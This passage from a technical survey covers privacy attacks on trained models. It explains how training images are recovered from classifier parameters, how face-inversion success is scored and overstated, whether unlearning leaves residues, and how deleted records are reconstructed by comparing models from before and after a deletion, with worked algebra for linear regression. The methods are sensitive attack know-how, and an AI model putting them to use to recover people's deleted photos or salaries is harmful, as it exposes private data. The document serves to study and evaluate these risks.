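The attacks above produce likenesses, but Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered actual training images from the parameters of a classifier. The images were slightly noisy but clearly recognisable. The method relies on a mathematical result about the parameters that training converges to.

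Consider a network Φ(*θ*; *x*) with parameters *θ* that sorts images into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, according to whether its output is positive or negative. Once it classifies every training image correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making the outputs larger. In 2019 and 2020, Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that under certain conditions the parameters then approach a particular direction. Up to scale, they satisfy the optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, of this problem: find the smallest parameters that give every training image an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The main condition is

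*θ* = *λ*₁*y*₁∇Φ(*θ*; *x*₁) + … + *λ*ₙ*y*ₙ∇Φ(*θ*; *x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the training images, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ their labels, and ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The weights *λ* are never negative, and are zero for every image whose output exceeds the minimum of 1. The trained parameters are therefore a weighted sum over the images on the margin, which the network classifies correctly by the smallest amount.

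In a linear model, the gradient for each image is the image itself, so the parameters are a single weighted sum of training images. An attacker cannot recover the images from that sum, because countless other sets of images have the same sum. A network with 1,000 hidden units contains many such sums, each including only the images that activate a particular unit, and together these sums can determine the images.

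As a rough test of whether there is enough information for reconstruction, Haim and colleagues say the network should have more parameters than the training images have pixel values. Their main network for CIFAR-10 images, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, passes because it has about 4.1 million parameters and its 500 training images contain 1.5 million pixel values. It would fail with 5,000 training images, which would contain 15 million.

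The attack starts from random candidate images and weights. It adjusts them to make the two sides of the equation as close to equal as possible, with penalties for negative weights and impossible pixel values. The attacker does not need to know exactly how many training images there were, as long as the number of candidates is at least twice that number.

On a toy problem with 20 points on a circle, the method recovered all 20, while ordinary inversion found seven. Haim and colleagues then trained one network to separate animals from vehicles and another to separate odd from even handwritten digits, each on 500 images. The attack recovered dozens of training images from each network, while ordinary inversion produced only blurry class averages. The good reconstructions came from images on the margin, as the theory predicts.

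However, the conditions favoured the attack. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes over the data, from unusually small starting weights in the first layer, and found that both choices improved the reconstructions. They also ran the attack 100 times with different settings, which gave 100,000 candidates, and picked the best by comparing them with the real training set. An attacker doesn't have that set and would need another way to tell a recovered photograph from a plausible but wrong image.

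In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) show that the equation alone cannot provide one. An attacker can often replace one image in a solution with two others on either side of it, or merge two images into one, and the equation still holds. If the training images don't vary in every possible direction, the equation has infinitely many solutions, some arbitrarily far from the real data. In one test on synthetic data, runs from different starting points satisfied the equation about equally well but differed greatly in how close they came to the training set.

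Refael and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on prior knowledge, such as the range of pixel values. When they shifted all the pixel values by an amount unknown to the attacker, reconstruction soon failed. The range is known for ordinary photographs, so this finding is more reassuring for unfamiliar kinds of data than for images. Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes the attack less reliable because it leaves more false solutions. Haim and colleagues saw better reconstructions with longer training, but they gave their attack the pixel range, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

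The method has spread slowly beyond its first setting. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended it to more than two classes and to other losses, on images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes this family of attacks as limited to training sets of at most a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks, though one version works on networks that build on a pretrained model. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) calls the theory incomplete, while *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) aims to provide guarantees for networks of realistic, finite size. In October 2026, *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) still tested reconstruction on 500 handwritten digits. An organisation that fine-tunes a small model on a few hundred records is more at risk from this attack than one that trains a large network on millions.

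### How to count a success

Class inversion has no single right answer, since any good likeness of the person will do. *The Secret Revealer* introduced the usual measure, attack accuracy, which is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier assigns to the intended person. The second classifier must differ from the target, because a reconstruction may contain patterns that only the target responds to. Other measures compare the features that a network computes from each image. Feature distance is the distance from the reconstruction to the average of the person's photographs, and nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest one. The most direct measure is to ask people to identify the person, as the 2015 study did, but this is slow and expensive.

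Attack accuracy can count failed reconstructions as successes. Researchers usually train the second classifier on the same private photographs and for the same task as the target, and adversarial examples that fool one network often fool another with similar training. Ho and colleagues tested for this by collecting reconstructions that did not resemble the intended person. An Inception-v3 network, the usual choice for evaluating high-resolution faces, still assigned 89% of them to that person. The same network matched fewer than 1% of strangers' photographs to the names the team had randomly paired with them.

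They then rescored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a Google model that handles images and text. They gave Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs and asked whether the images showed the same person. The table gives some of the results. Its last column is the false-positive rate, the share of the reconstructions Gemini rejected that the second classifier had accepted.

| Attack and source of the generator's images | Private photographs | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini | False-positive rate |
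|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, Flickr portraits | FaceScrub | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
| IF-GMI, Flickr portraits | FaceScrub | 95.9% | 34.5% | 94.6% |
| IF-GMI, portraits from works of art | FaceScrub | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI, other CelebA photographs | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| LOMMA, other CelebA photographs | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% | 90.7% |
| KEDMI, Flickr portraits | CelebA | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

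Across all the attacks on models without special defences, the false-positive rate ranged from 41% to 99%. This rate is the share of failed reconstructions that were wrongly counted as successes, so it doesn't measure how many of the claimed successes were false. For the Plug & Play attack in the table, about seven in ten claimed successes were false. PLG-MI had the highest false-positive rate, but only about a quarter of its claimed successes were false, because most of its reconstructions did resemble the person.

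Gemini also misjudges some reconstructions. Ho and colleagues had four people judge 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of those that the people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. When most reconstructions fail, Gemini is therefore more likely to overestimate the success rate than underestimate it. In another comparison with human judgement, the false-positive rate was 44% for the second classifier and 15% for Gemini. The flaw appears whether people or Gemini judge the reconstructions, but its measured size differs.

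Earlier success figures of more than 90% should therefore be treated with caution. No attack in the 27 set-ups exceeded 80% by Gemini's count, and the high-resolution attacks on FaceScrub mostly fell to around 30%. Older figures, such as those for GMI, came from the same kind of classifier and may also be inflated. But the attacks remain a threat. When the generator had learned from photographs similar to the private ones, KEDMI, PLG-MI and LOMMA each succeeded for about two thirds or more of their reconstructions. The boundary method, a label-only attack, reached 73% by Gemini's count.

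Smith and colleagues argue that standard evaluations can also understate the leak. They scored the same reconstructions with the usual Inception-v3 network and with a version trained to withstand adversarial examples, which relies more on visible features. Switching to the second network lowered the success rate from 82.3% to 46.3% for an ordinary FaceScrub model, consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding, but raised it from 43.0% to 90.1% for a target model that had also been trained this way. Smith and colleagues do not treat either classifier as ground truth. Their improved success rate of 96.9% comes from the usual network, so it probably includes many false positives, although the reconstructions also became closer to the real photographs in the features of a separate face network.

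Even a perfect judge of whether a reconstruction looks like a person could not determine whether an attack has recovered a particular photograph of them. If one of an employee's many photographs is deleted, attack accuracy will probably stay the same. To detect a trace of the deleted photograph, a tester would have to compare reconstructions with that photograph, then check whether attacks on the reference model retrained without it produce equally close ones.

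## Inverting a model after it has unlearned

Suppose an employer's face recogniser has unlearned a former employee, and an attacker has the new version but not the old one. An attack that uses only the new model is a single-model attack. Providers usually overwrite the old model when they release the new one, so more people could try a single-model attack than the attack in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), which needs both models.

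If the attacker inverts the new model and gets a recognisable face, it is tempting to conclude that the unlearning failed. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Unlearning left information about the forget set in the parameters.
2. Inversion can extract that information.
3. The reconstruction comes from that information, and not from the retain set or the attacker's image generator.

### What stays in the parameters

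Exact unlearning leaves a single-model attack nothing extra to find, because the new model has the same distribution as one that never had the data. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, give a looser definition for approximate methods. For every set *S* of possible parameter values, it requires

Pr(unlearned model is in *S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr(retrained reference is in *S*) + *ζ*

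and the same with the two models swapped. When *ε* and *ζ* are both zero, this is exact unlearning.

A method that meets this definition limits every attack that uses only one model. Let *S* be the set of models from which a given attack would recover the employee's face. If *ε* is 0.1, *ζ* is 0.01 and the attack works on 20% of retrained reference models, it can work on at most 23.1% of unlearned models.

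Most approximate methods offer no such guarantee, so developers often check only that accuracy on the forget set has fallen. Zhang and colleagues show why this check can mislead. They took networks trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class's images had been altered to be hard to learn, and unlearned that class by several methods. They then tried to restore accuracy on the clean versions of those images while changing the parameters only slightly. During recovery, models unlearned with influence functions or gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the forget set) behaved very differently from the retrained reference model. Only fine-tuning, which continues training on other data, produced a model that behaved much like the reference.

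Such results arise partly because a classifier can stop predicting a class but still be able to distinguish it from others. Most of a network's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer, the classification head, turns the features into a score for each class. An unlearning method can reduce accuracy on a class to zero by changing how the head uses the features, while hardly changing the features.

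Feng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FG-OrIU*, tested for this on a face recogniser for 100 people. They froze everything except the head and trained a new head on the entire training set, including the forgotten people. With existing unlearning methods, the new head restored between 15% and 70% of the original accuracy on the forgotten people. They report that recovery was infeasible with their own method, which also changes the features.

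This test needs the parameters, the retain set and the deleted photographs with their correct labels. Anyone who has those photographs can already see what the forgotten employee looks like. The test produces a working classifier, not an image or any other fact about the deleted data, so it is not inversion. It is a useful check for a provider that still holds the forget set, but it doesn't describe a realistic theft of photographs.

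A successful new head also does not prove that anything remains of the forget set. Features learned from some faces help to separate other faces, and recognition systems that compare embeddings depend on this. A fair test would therefore also train a new head on the retrained reference model. The retraining baseline in *FG-OrIU* is too weak for this test, because Feng and colleagues trained it only for as long as the unlearning methods ran. After 20 people were removed, it recognised fewer than 10% of the remaining faces, compared with 74% for the original model.

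*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2025) makes this comparison, using an attack that needs only five images of each forgotten class. The attacker passes the five images through the unlearned network, averages their features and uses the average, scaled to length one, as the head's new weights for that class. The attacker then blends these with the old weights so that accuracy on the retained classes falls by no more than one percentage point. The table shows how many of the forgotten training images the altered models classified correctly.

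| Model before the attack | CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | CIFAR-100, ten classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Boundary Expand | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SalUn | 95.3% | 11.7% |
| DELETE | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| UNSC | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Fisher | 23.9% | 96.7% |
| Spotter, stronger setting | 0.2% | 3.0% |

A network that had never seen the CIFAR-10 class still recognised 58.7% of its images after the attack. Only a score above that figure suggests that an unlearned model retains traces of the class, and the excess is about 41 points for Boundary Expand and 12 for UNSC. A low score can also be misleading, as with SalUn's 11.7% on CIFAR-100, where the model was so damaged that it classified only 23% of the retained training images correctly.

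Spotter, Ha and colleagues' own method, deliberately scatters the features of the forgotten class. This makes the class hard to restore, but if the model then handles the class far worse than the reference does, it doesn't resemble a model that never saw the class. Ha and colleagues answer that retraining is only partly suitable as a standard for removing a whole class or concept, because retraining removes the effect of particular samples. That may be right for an owner who wants to suppress a concept, but someone who wants her photographs deleted is entitled only to a model that resembles the reference.

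### Recalling the labels of deleted images

Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025) give better evidence of a residue in *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*. They deleted half of the training images in each of five classes and applied eight approximate unlearning methods. Their attacker has the deleted images, mixed with ordinary test images, but no labels, and tries to recover the labels from the unlearned model.

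The unlearned model labels blends of these images, often wrongly, and the attacker trains a second, "student" model on the labeled blends. For each class, the attacker then picks the images on which both models most confidently agree and trains the student on those. The attacker alternates these two steps for several rounds. An attacker who can only query the unlearned model ends up with the student, while one who has the parameters can also retrain the unlearned model itself.

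After SalUn was used on CIFAR-10, the model labelled 11.7% of the deleted images correctly. The attack raised this to 61.5% through queries and 99.7% with access to the parameters. The methods that did the least damage to the rest of the model tended to be the easiest to reverse through queries, which Sui and colleagues call "precise forgetting, easy recalling".

A correct label does not by itself show that the model retains anything about a deleted image. Half of each class stayed in the training data, so a model retrained without the deleted images would also recognise many of them. Sui and colleagues did not test such a model, but the test images in the attacker's collection provide a rough substitute, since no version of the model had trained on them before the attack. If nothing about the deleted images remained, the attack should do about as well on them as on the test images.

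With queries only, the attack did worse on the deleted images than on the test images for all eight methods on CIFAR-100, so everything it recovered could have come from the retained half. With the parameters, it did better on the deleted images for all eight, by 9 to 39 percentage points. For SalUn, the figures were 94.5% on the deleted images and 56.4% on the test images. The comparison isn't exact, because the deleted images came from five classes and the test images from all hundred. Still, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain most of a 38-point gap, so the parameters probably retained something about the individual deleted images.

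This attack is not inversion either, because the attacker already has the images and infers their labels, whereas inversion reconstructs an image from a label. The attack supports the premise that information can survive unlearning, but it does not show whether an attacker without the images could reconstruct them.

Feng and colleagues came closer to reconstruction by passing forgotten images through unlearned models and rebuilding them from the resulting features. The results were blurred but recognisable, scoring between 0.34 and 0.75 for existing methods on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. However, this doesn't show that the models' parameters had stored the images, because a good network's features describe any image it is given, including one it has never seen.

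### Inversion as a test of forgetting

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, used inversion to test whether a class had been removed from a model. They trained a network on handwritten digits, removed the digit 3 in three ways, and inverted the output for that class at several stages of the removal. Their attacker has the latest model's parameters, but no earlier version of the model and no information about what the class represents.

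One way of removing the 3s was to continue training the network on the other nine digits, in the hope that new learning would overwrite the old. Graves and colleagues call this naive retraining, but it starts from the old parameters, so the result is not a retrained reference. They also tried giving every 3 a random wrong label and training on the altered data. The last method, amnesiac unlearning, requires the provider to keep a record of how each batch of examples changed the parameters during training. To delete data, the provider subtracts the changes from every batch that contained it:

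new parameters = old parameters − sum of the changes from the affected batches

The result is only approximate, because each update depended on the parameters at that moment. Training without the affected batches would have produced different updates for every later batch.

The team inverted the networks with a modified version of the 2015 face attack, which started from slight random noise and ran for a fixed number of steps. After ten passes of naive retraining, the images were still somewhat recognisable as a 3. Unlearning with random labels removed the shape almost at once. Amnesiac unlearning left dark, jumbled images with traces of the 3, which became almost unrecognisable after five to ten further training passes on the other digits.

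Graves and colleagues found no satisfactory measure of how recognisable an image is, so they judged the results by eye. They also ran several attacks on each model and kept the images that looked most like a 3. An attacker who didn't know what the class contained couldn't select images this way, so the successful attacks may look more impressive than they would in practice. The failed attacks are more convincing, because even the best images showed little.

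The experiment shows that inversion can extract a residue in some cases. No image generator was used that could have supplied the shape, and although other digits share some strokes with a 3, they are an unlikely source for the whole figure. A comparison with a network trained from scratch without any 3s would have settled the point, but the experiment did not include one. Graves and colleagues warn that inversion and membership inference do not measure how much information a model has retained, because a model that resists both might still leak private data in another way.

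A class of handwritten 3s is also an easier target than the data in most deletion requests. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024) point out in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* that ordinary inversion produces a class representative, so it can only test the removal of a whole class.

To test whether single images had been removed, Xu and colleagues adapted Haim and colleagues' method for recovering training images from a network's parameters. They added a term that rewards confident predictions, to recover images beyond those on the margin. A trusted third party runs the recovery before and after unlearning. If it recovers a close match to the deleted image before but not after, they conclude that the provider carried out the deletion request. When they deleted individual images, the closeness of the match changed clearly, while the model's accuracy on those images and the success of membership inference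 barely changed. In some cases, unlearning by fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the influence of the images it was meant to remove.

The scheme treats a failed recovery as proof that the provider unlearned the image, which is risky. The recovery relies on an equation that holds when training has nearly converged. Xu and colleagues assume that the unlearned model also satisfies it, but a newly edited model may not. A small change to the parameters could make the recovery fail while leaving most of the information about the image in the model.

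### When a failed inversion identifies the deleted class

A failed inversion can still give an attacker information. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which class a provider had removed, using only the model released afterwards. They tested five unlearning methods, including full retraining, on four datasets of small images with ten classes each.

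In the white-box version, the attacker searches for one image for each class that the model confidently assigns to that class. Each search starts from random noise and minimises the cross-entropy loss plus penalties for extreme pixel values and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The attacker repeats the search from several starting points, keeps the image with the lowest loss, and records the probabilities the model gives it.

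The images look like noise, as they usually do when someone inverts a deep network without a generator. The model still assigns a high maximum probability to the images for classes that remain in the training data, but the search finds no such image for the forgotten class. The attacker can therefore identify the forgotten class from the probabilities, without recognising anything in the images.

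One rule for picking it out uses the mean and standard deviation of the ten maximum probabilities, and flags any class that falls below

mean − *α* × standard deviation

where the attacker chooses *α*. Suppose nine classes reach 0.98 and one reaches only 0.30. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation 0.20, so with *α* = 1 the cut-off is about 0.71 and the rule flags the right class. If five classes had been forgotten, the mean would be 0.64, the standard deviation 0.34 and the cut-off 0.30, and the rule would flag none of them. This may help to explain why the white-box attack became much less accurate in a test on house numbers once the provider had removed more than four classes.

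The other rule uses entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads it across many classes. The attacker sorts the results into two groups and assumes the group with the higher average entropy contains the forgotten classes.

A black-box attacker sees only the probabilities the model returns, so Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random images, favours those that score highest for the chosen class, combines parts of them and adds small random changes. After many generations, the attacker applies the same two rules to the best image for each class.

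Zheng and colleagues measure success as the share of classes correctly identified as forgotten or retained, and treat 50% as the result of guessing, which is too low a baseline. When a provider has removed one class in ten, an attacker who always answers "retained" scores 90%, and one who picks a class at random as the forgotten one scores 82% on average. The white-box attacks clearly beat both, averaging about 98.5%. The black-box attacks averaged about 77%, so on this measure they offer no good evidence that an attacker limited to queries can find a single forgotten class. With three classes removed, always answering "retained" would score 70%, while the white-box attacks averaged about 90% and the black-box attacks about 75%.

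The white-box attacks did just as well against full retraining, with averages of 99.75% and 100% for one forgotten class. A retrained model has no residue of the deleted images, so a residue can't be what gave the class away. The model still has an output for the removed class, but training never rewarded a high score there. Removing that output wouldn't hide the deletion from anyone who knew the original list of classes. (On the handwritten digits, the retrained network oddly still classified 28% of the forgotten class correctly, but on the other three collections the figure was below 0.2%.)

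Zheng and colleagues also describe an attack on the parameters that involves no inversion but requires a small amount of training data. The attacker copies the unlearned network's feature layers and trains new final layers on small samples, some from retained classes and some from data outside the retain set. The new final layers' weights tend to be closer to the unlearned network's when the sample comes from a retained class. The best version, which feeds the differences between the weights to a decision tree, averaged 91.6% when one class was missing and 96.1% when three were. Unlike the inversion attacks, it did not get worse as the number of forgotten classes grew.

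These attacks reveal that data has been deleted. In a face recogniser, an attacker who could match the deleted class to a name might learn that a particular person had left or had asked to be removed, but not what that person looks like.

### Comparing the result with a retrained reference

To find out whether a reconstruction comes from a residue, a tester has to run the same attack, with the same generator and number of attempts, on the unlearned model and the retrained reference. Because training is random, the tester needs success rates over several models of each kind.

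The clearest sign of a residue is an attack that works on the unlearned model but not on the reference. Suppose an attack recovers the employee's face from 60 of 100 unlearned models and 5 of 100 references. The retain set and the attacker's generator were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Lenient judging of likeness can't easily explain it either, because the same judge assessed both sets of images.

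If the attack works equally well on both models, the reconstruction isn't evidence of a residue. This is likely when the forget set contains only one of the employee's fifty photographs. It can also happen when the attacker's public photographs include her or someone very like her. The attacker has no reference model, so they can't tell from the image whether it is evidence of a residue. A small residue could still be present, since a good likeness from the retain set might hide whatever the deleted photograph added.

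The attack may work on the reference model but fail on the unlearned one. If the employer deletes one photograph and inversion can no longer produce the employee's face, the unlearning has damaged a class that the model should have retained. This failure could look like strong privacy protection, or alert an attacker that someone had tampered with that class.

If inversion fails on both the unlearned model and a model retrained without the data, the result is consistent with forgetting. Shafi K. P. and colleagues describe an experiment by Chundawat and colleagues, who inverted an original model, a model retrained without one class, and a model that had unlearned the class. The original yielded a recognisable representative of the class, while the other two yielded random patterns. The result on the original showed that the attack could work when the class was present. If an attack also fails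 on the original, its failure on the unlearned model doesn't show whether that model has forgotten the class.

Even with that check, a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. A residue of the deleted data may be too faint for a search that starts from noise but enough for one that uses a good generator. *Gone but Not Forgotten*, by Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, similarly found that unlearning methods that withstood the simple membership inference attack used in most evaluations did not necessarily withstand stronger ones. In the results of Sui and colleagues, a model seemed to have lost the labels of nearly nine in ten deleted images, but an attacker who could retrain it recovered almost all of them.

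Graves et al., Chundawat et al. and Zheng et al. all ran their inversion experiments on unlearned models using searches without a trained image generator. Zheng et al. excluded generators because they wanted to model an attacker who knows nothing about the training data. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of what the far stronger attacks on face recognisers developed in recent years could recover from an unlearned one.

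The full comparison requires a reference model trained on the retain set, but a provider that had one could release it and would not need approximate unlearning. The comparison is therefore most useful on smaller models, which a developer can retrain several times to test an unlearning method before relying on it for a model that is too expensive to retrain.

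## Why comparing two models can reveal a deleted record

A two-model attack compares the models from before and after a deletion. It can recover the deleted record even if the provider retrained from scratch, because the difference between the two models depends on that record.

In the salary model, suppose that 199 of the 200 nurses earn €40,000 and one earns €50,000, so their shared parameter is €40,050. The better-paid nurse asks her employer to delete her record, and after retraining the parameter is €40,000. Anyone who saw both figures and knows how many nurses there were can compute

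200 × 40,050 − 199 × 40,000 = 50,000

which is her salary. Neither average gives it away alone. Her colleagues' records hid hers well until she asked for the deletion.

### The gap in the retraining standard

The employer in this example did everything that exact unlearning requires, but that standard applies only to the new model, and the attacker has both the old and new models. If she had never been in the data, an observer would have seen €40,000 both times.

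Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, trace the problem to the definition of unlearning. Requiring each output to match retraining doesn't limit what the outputs reveal together, which a privacy guarantee must do. Even one deletion exposes the system both before and after the change, so they argue that any such guarantee must cover the whole sequence of releases.

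Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, argue that a deletion can expose other people as well as the person who requested it. This is their answer to the view that deletion is about control rather than secrecy, and that people may accept the exposure if they know about it. They also found that the existing definitions strict enough to prevent such comparisons rule out ordinary services, such as publishing an exact sum or running a bulletin board from which users can remove their messages.

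Overwriting the old model does not solve the problem either. Someone may have downloaded a copy. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone may also have saved the old model's answers to earlier queries.

### Detecting a deletion

Chen and colleagues were the first to use the pair of models for membership inference. Their attacker has a complete record and wants to know whether the provider has deleted it. The attacker sends the record to both models and gets two lists of confidence scores. A classifier predicts from the two lists, or from the difference between them, whether the record was in the old training data but not the new. To train this classifier, the attacker builds shadow models, deletes known records from their training data and retrains them.

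The table compares the AUC of this attack with that of ordinary membership inference on the old model alone. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record that was in neither training set, so guessing gives 0.5. The provider retrained the model from scratch in every case.

| Model | Data | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Insta-NY | 0.490 | 0.983 |
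| Small neural network | Insta-NY | 0.553 | 0.619 |
| Decision tree | Adult | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Small neural network | Adult | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| DenseNet, a deep network | CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

For the logistic regression and the decision tree, the old model alone gave the attacker nothing useful, but comparing it with the new model exposed most deletions. The small networks leaked much less, possibly because randomness in training also changes their scores and obscures the effect of one record.

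An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the deleted record, not just recognise it. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. The classifier was trained on images of handwritten symbols, labelled by language. The attacker sends many other symbols to the model from before the deletion and the model from after it, and keeps those whose label changes, since the deleted image must have been their nearest neighbour. The attacker then reconstructs that image by making each pixel black or white, whichever is more common at that position in the kept images.

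This attack needs only labels, and it reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted images. A similar vote that did not use the deletion, taken among all symbols the old model labelled correctly, produced nothing meaningful. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an easy target, though, because they store their training images.

### Recovering a record from two regressions

A linear regression stores only one coefficient per feature, not the records it was fitted to. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* that comparing two linear regressions, one fitted with a record and one without it, can still reveal the whole record.

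Write a record's features as a list *x*, beginning with a constant feature that is always 1, so that the intercept is just another coefficient. The model predicts *x*ᵀ*b*, the sum of each feature times its coefficient. Let *A* be the matrix *X*ᵀ*X* of the full data, whose entries are the sums, over all training records, of the product of two features. Let *c* be the sum of every record's features multiplied by its true value *y*. The coefficients with the smallest squared error, *b*₁, satisfy

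*A* *b*₁ = *c*

Deleting the record (*x*, *y*) removes its contribution from both sides, so the new coefficients *b*₂ satisfy

(*A* − *xx*ᵀ) *b*₂ = *c* − *xy*

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

*A*(*b*₁ − *b*₂) = *x*(*y* − *x*ᵀ*b*₂)

The bracket on the right is the residual, a single number equal to the deleted record's *y* minus the new model's prediction for it. The right-hand side is the record's features multiplied by this residual. Because the constant feature is 1, the first entry is the residual. Dividing the other entries by it gives the remaining features, and adding it to the new model's prediction gives *y*.

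(Bertran and colleagues print the equation with an extra divisor, which belongs to the version that uses the retained data's matrix. This does not affect the features they recover, because any common factor cancels.)

Suppose, for example, that the retained points (*x*, *y*) are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the deleted point is (4, 8). The retained points lie on the line *y* = *x*, so *b*₂ = (0, 1). With the deleted point included, the best line has an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 71/35, or about 2.029. The matrix *A* has rows (4, 7) and (7, 21), because there are four points, their *x* values add up to 7 and the squares of those values add up to 21. The difference *b*₁ − *b*₂ is (−0.8, 36/35), and multiplying it by *A* gives

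4 × (−0.8) + 7 × 36/35 = 4

7 × (−0.8) + 21 × 36/35 = 16

The first number is the residual, 4. Dividing 16 by 4 gives *x* = 4. The new line predicts 4 at *x* = 4, and adding the residual gives *y* = 4 + 4 = 8. The attacker has recovered the deleted point, (4, 8), exactly.

A record that lies on the new line is safe from this attack. If the deleted point had been (4, 4), both lines would have been *y* = *x*, leaving no difference to analyse. The further a record is from the pattern of the others, the more its deletion moves the line.

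### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs both sets of coefficients, and for a plain linear regression, queries are enough to get them. In the example, the predictions at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 determine the line, so an attacker who queried the model at both points before and after the deletion has everything except *A*.

*A* is harder to get because it comes from the private data. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records drawn from the same population, since the average product of two features should be similar in both samples. The estimate improves as the public sample grows, but it can be poor when the sample is small. If the attacker in the example had only four public points, with *x* values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the estimated matrix would have rows (4, 6) and (6, 14), and the attack would give roughly (3.2, 6.2) instead of (4, 8).

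To recover *y*, but not *x*, the attacker must also scale the matrix to the size of the private dataset. If every entry of *A* in the example were twice as large, the result would be (8, 32). The ratio would still give *x* = 4, but the residual would seem to be 8 and the attacker would calculate *y* as 12.

Many providers use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The penalty adds a number *λ* to the diagonal of *A*, and the equation still holds exactly with this addition. Bertran and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know *λ* and treats it as zero. An attacker who knew the true *λ* and the true matrix could recover the deleted record perfectly.

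Some attackers need no public data. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) describes a shared training system in which a participant can work out the penalised matrix exactly by submitting known changes and observing how the model responds.

The attack also assumes that nothing else changed between the two models. If the provider added records or chose a new *λ* at the same time, the difference would also include the effects of those changes.

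### When several records go at once

If the provider deletes several records before releasing a new model, the same algebra gives a sum over all of them:

*A*(*b*₁ − *b*₂) = *r*₁*x*₁ + *r*₂*x*₂ + …

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the deleted records' features and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are their residuals. The attacker gets a mixture, and in general cannot separate it.

Suppose the example data had also included (3, 1), and the provider deleted it together with (4, 8). The new line is still *y* = *x*, so the residuals are −2 and 4. The sum is −2 × (1, 3) + 4 × (1, 4) = (2, 10). An attacker who assumed a single deletion would reconstruct (5, 7), which was never in the data.

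Batching offers less protection if the attacker knows some of the records in the batch. If (3, 1) was the attacker's own record, the attacker can subtract its contribution, −2 × (1, 3), and recover (4, 8) as before.

Bertran and colleagues tested only single deletions. Evidence on batches comes mainly from attacks in which the attacker already holds a candidate record and only has to check whether it was deleted, which is easier than reconstructing it. Chen and colleagues found that their attack's AUC against a logistic regression trained on Insta-NY fell from 0.972 for one deleted record to 0.842 when the provider deleted 0.2% of the records together. Gao and colleagues tested the deletion of 100 images at once from networks trained on at least 15,000 images. Given one deleted image and one retained image, their attack still usually picked the deleted one.

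### Other losses

With cross-entropy loss, there is no exact formula for how a deletion changes the parameters, but an approximation works in much the same way.

At the old parameters *b*₁, training has reached a minimum, so the gradients of all the training records add up to zero. Without the deleted record, the remaining gradients add up to −*g*, where *g* is the deleted record's gradient. Retraining has to bring this sum back to zero. When the parameters move from *b*₁ to *b*₂, the sum changes by approximately *H*(*b*₂ − *b*₁), where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss on the retained records. Therefore

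*g* ≈ *H*(*b*₂ − *b*₁)

The deleted record's gradient is approximately the Hessian times the change in parameters (after deletion minus before). This formula is exact for linear regression. Releasing both models is therefore roughly equivalent to releasing that gradient, which the attacker can then use to reconstruct the record by gradient inversion. As with *A*, the attacker can estimate the Hessian from public data.

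In a linear classifier, the gradient reveals both the deleted record's label and its features. The part of the gradient for each class is the feature vector *x* multiplied by a number: *p* − 1 for the correct class and *p* for every other class, where *p* is the old model's probability for that class. If the model gave the record probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class was correct, the multipliers are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradient entries for the constant feature equal these multipliers. The negative one identifies the label, and dividing any class's part of the gradient by its multiplier gives the features. If the old model was almost certain of the correct label, all the multipliers are close to zero, and small errors in the estimated gradient can obscure the record.

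Some models use a fixed transformation to turn the input into an embedding before the linear part, as when a developer retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network. In this case, the attacker recovers the deleted record's embedding and then searches for an input that produces it. The approximation becomes less reliable as the loss becomes less like a quadratic function, so deep networks whose layers are all retrained require other methods.

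### How well the attack worked

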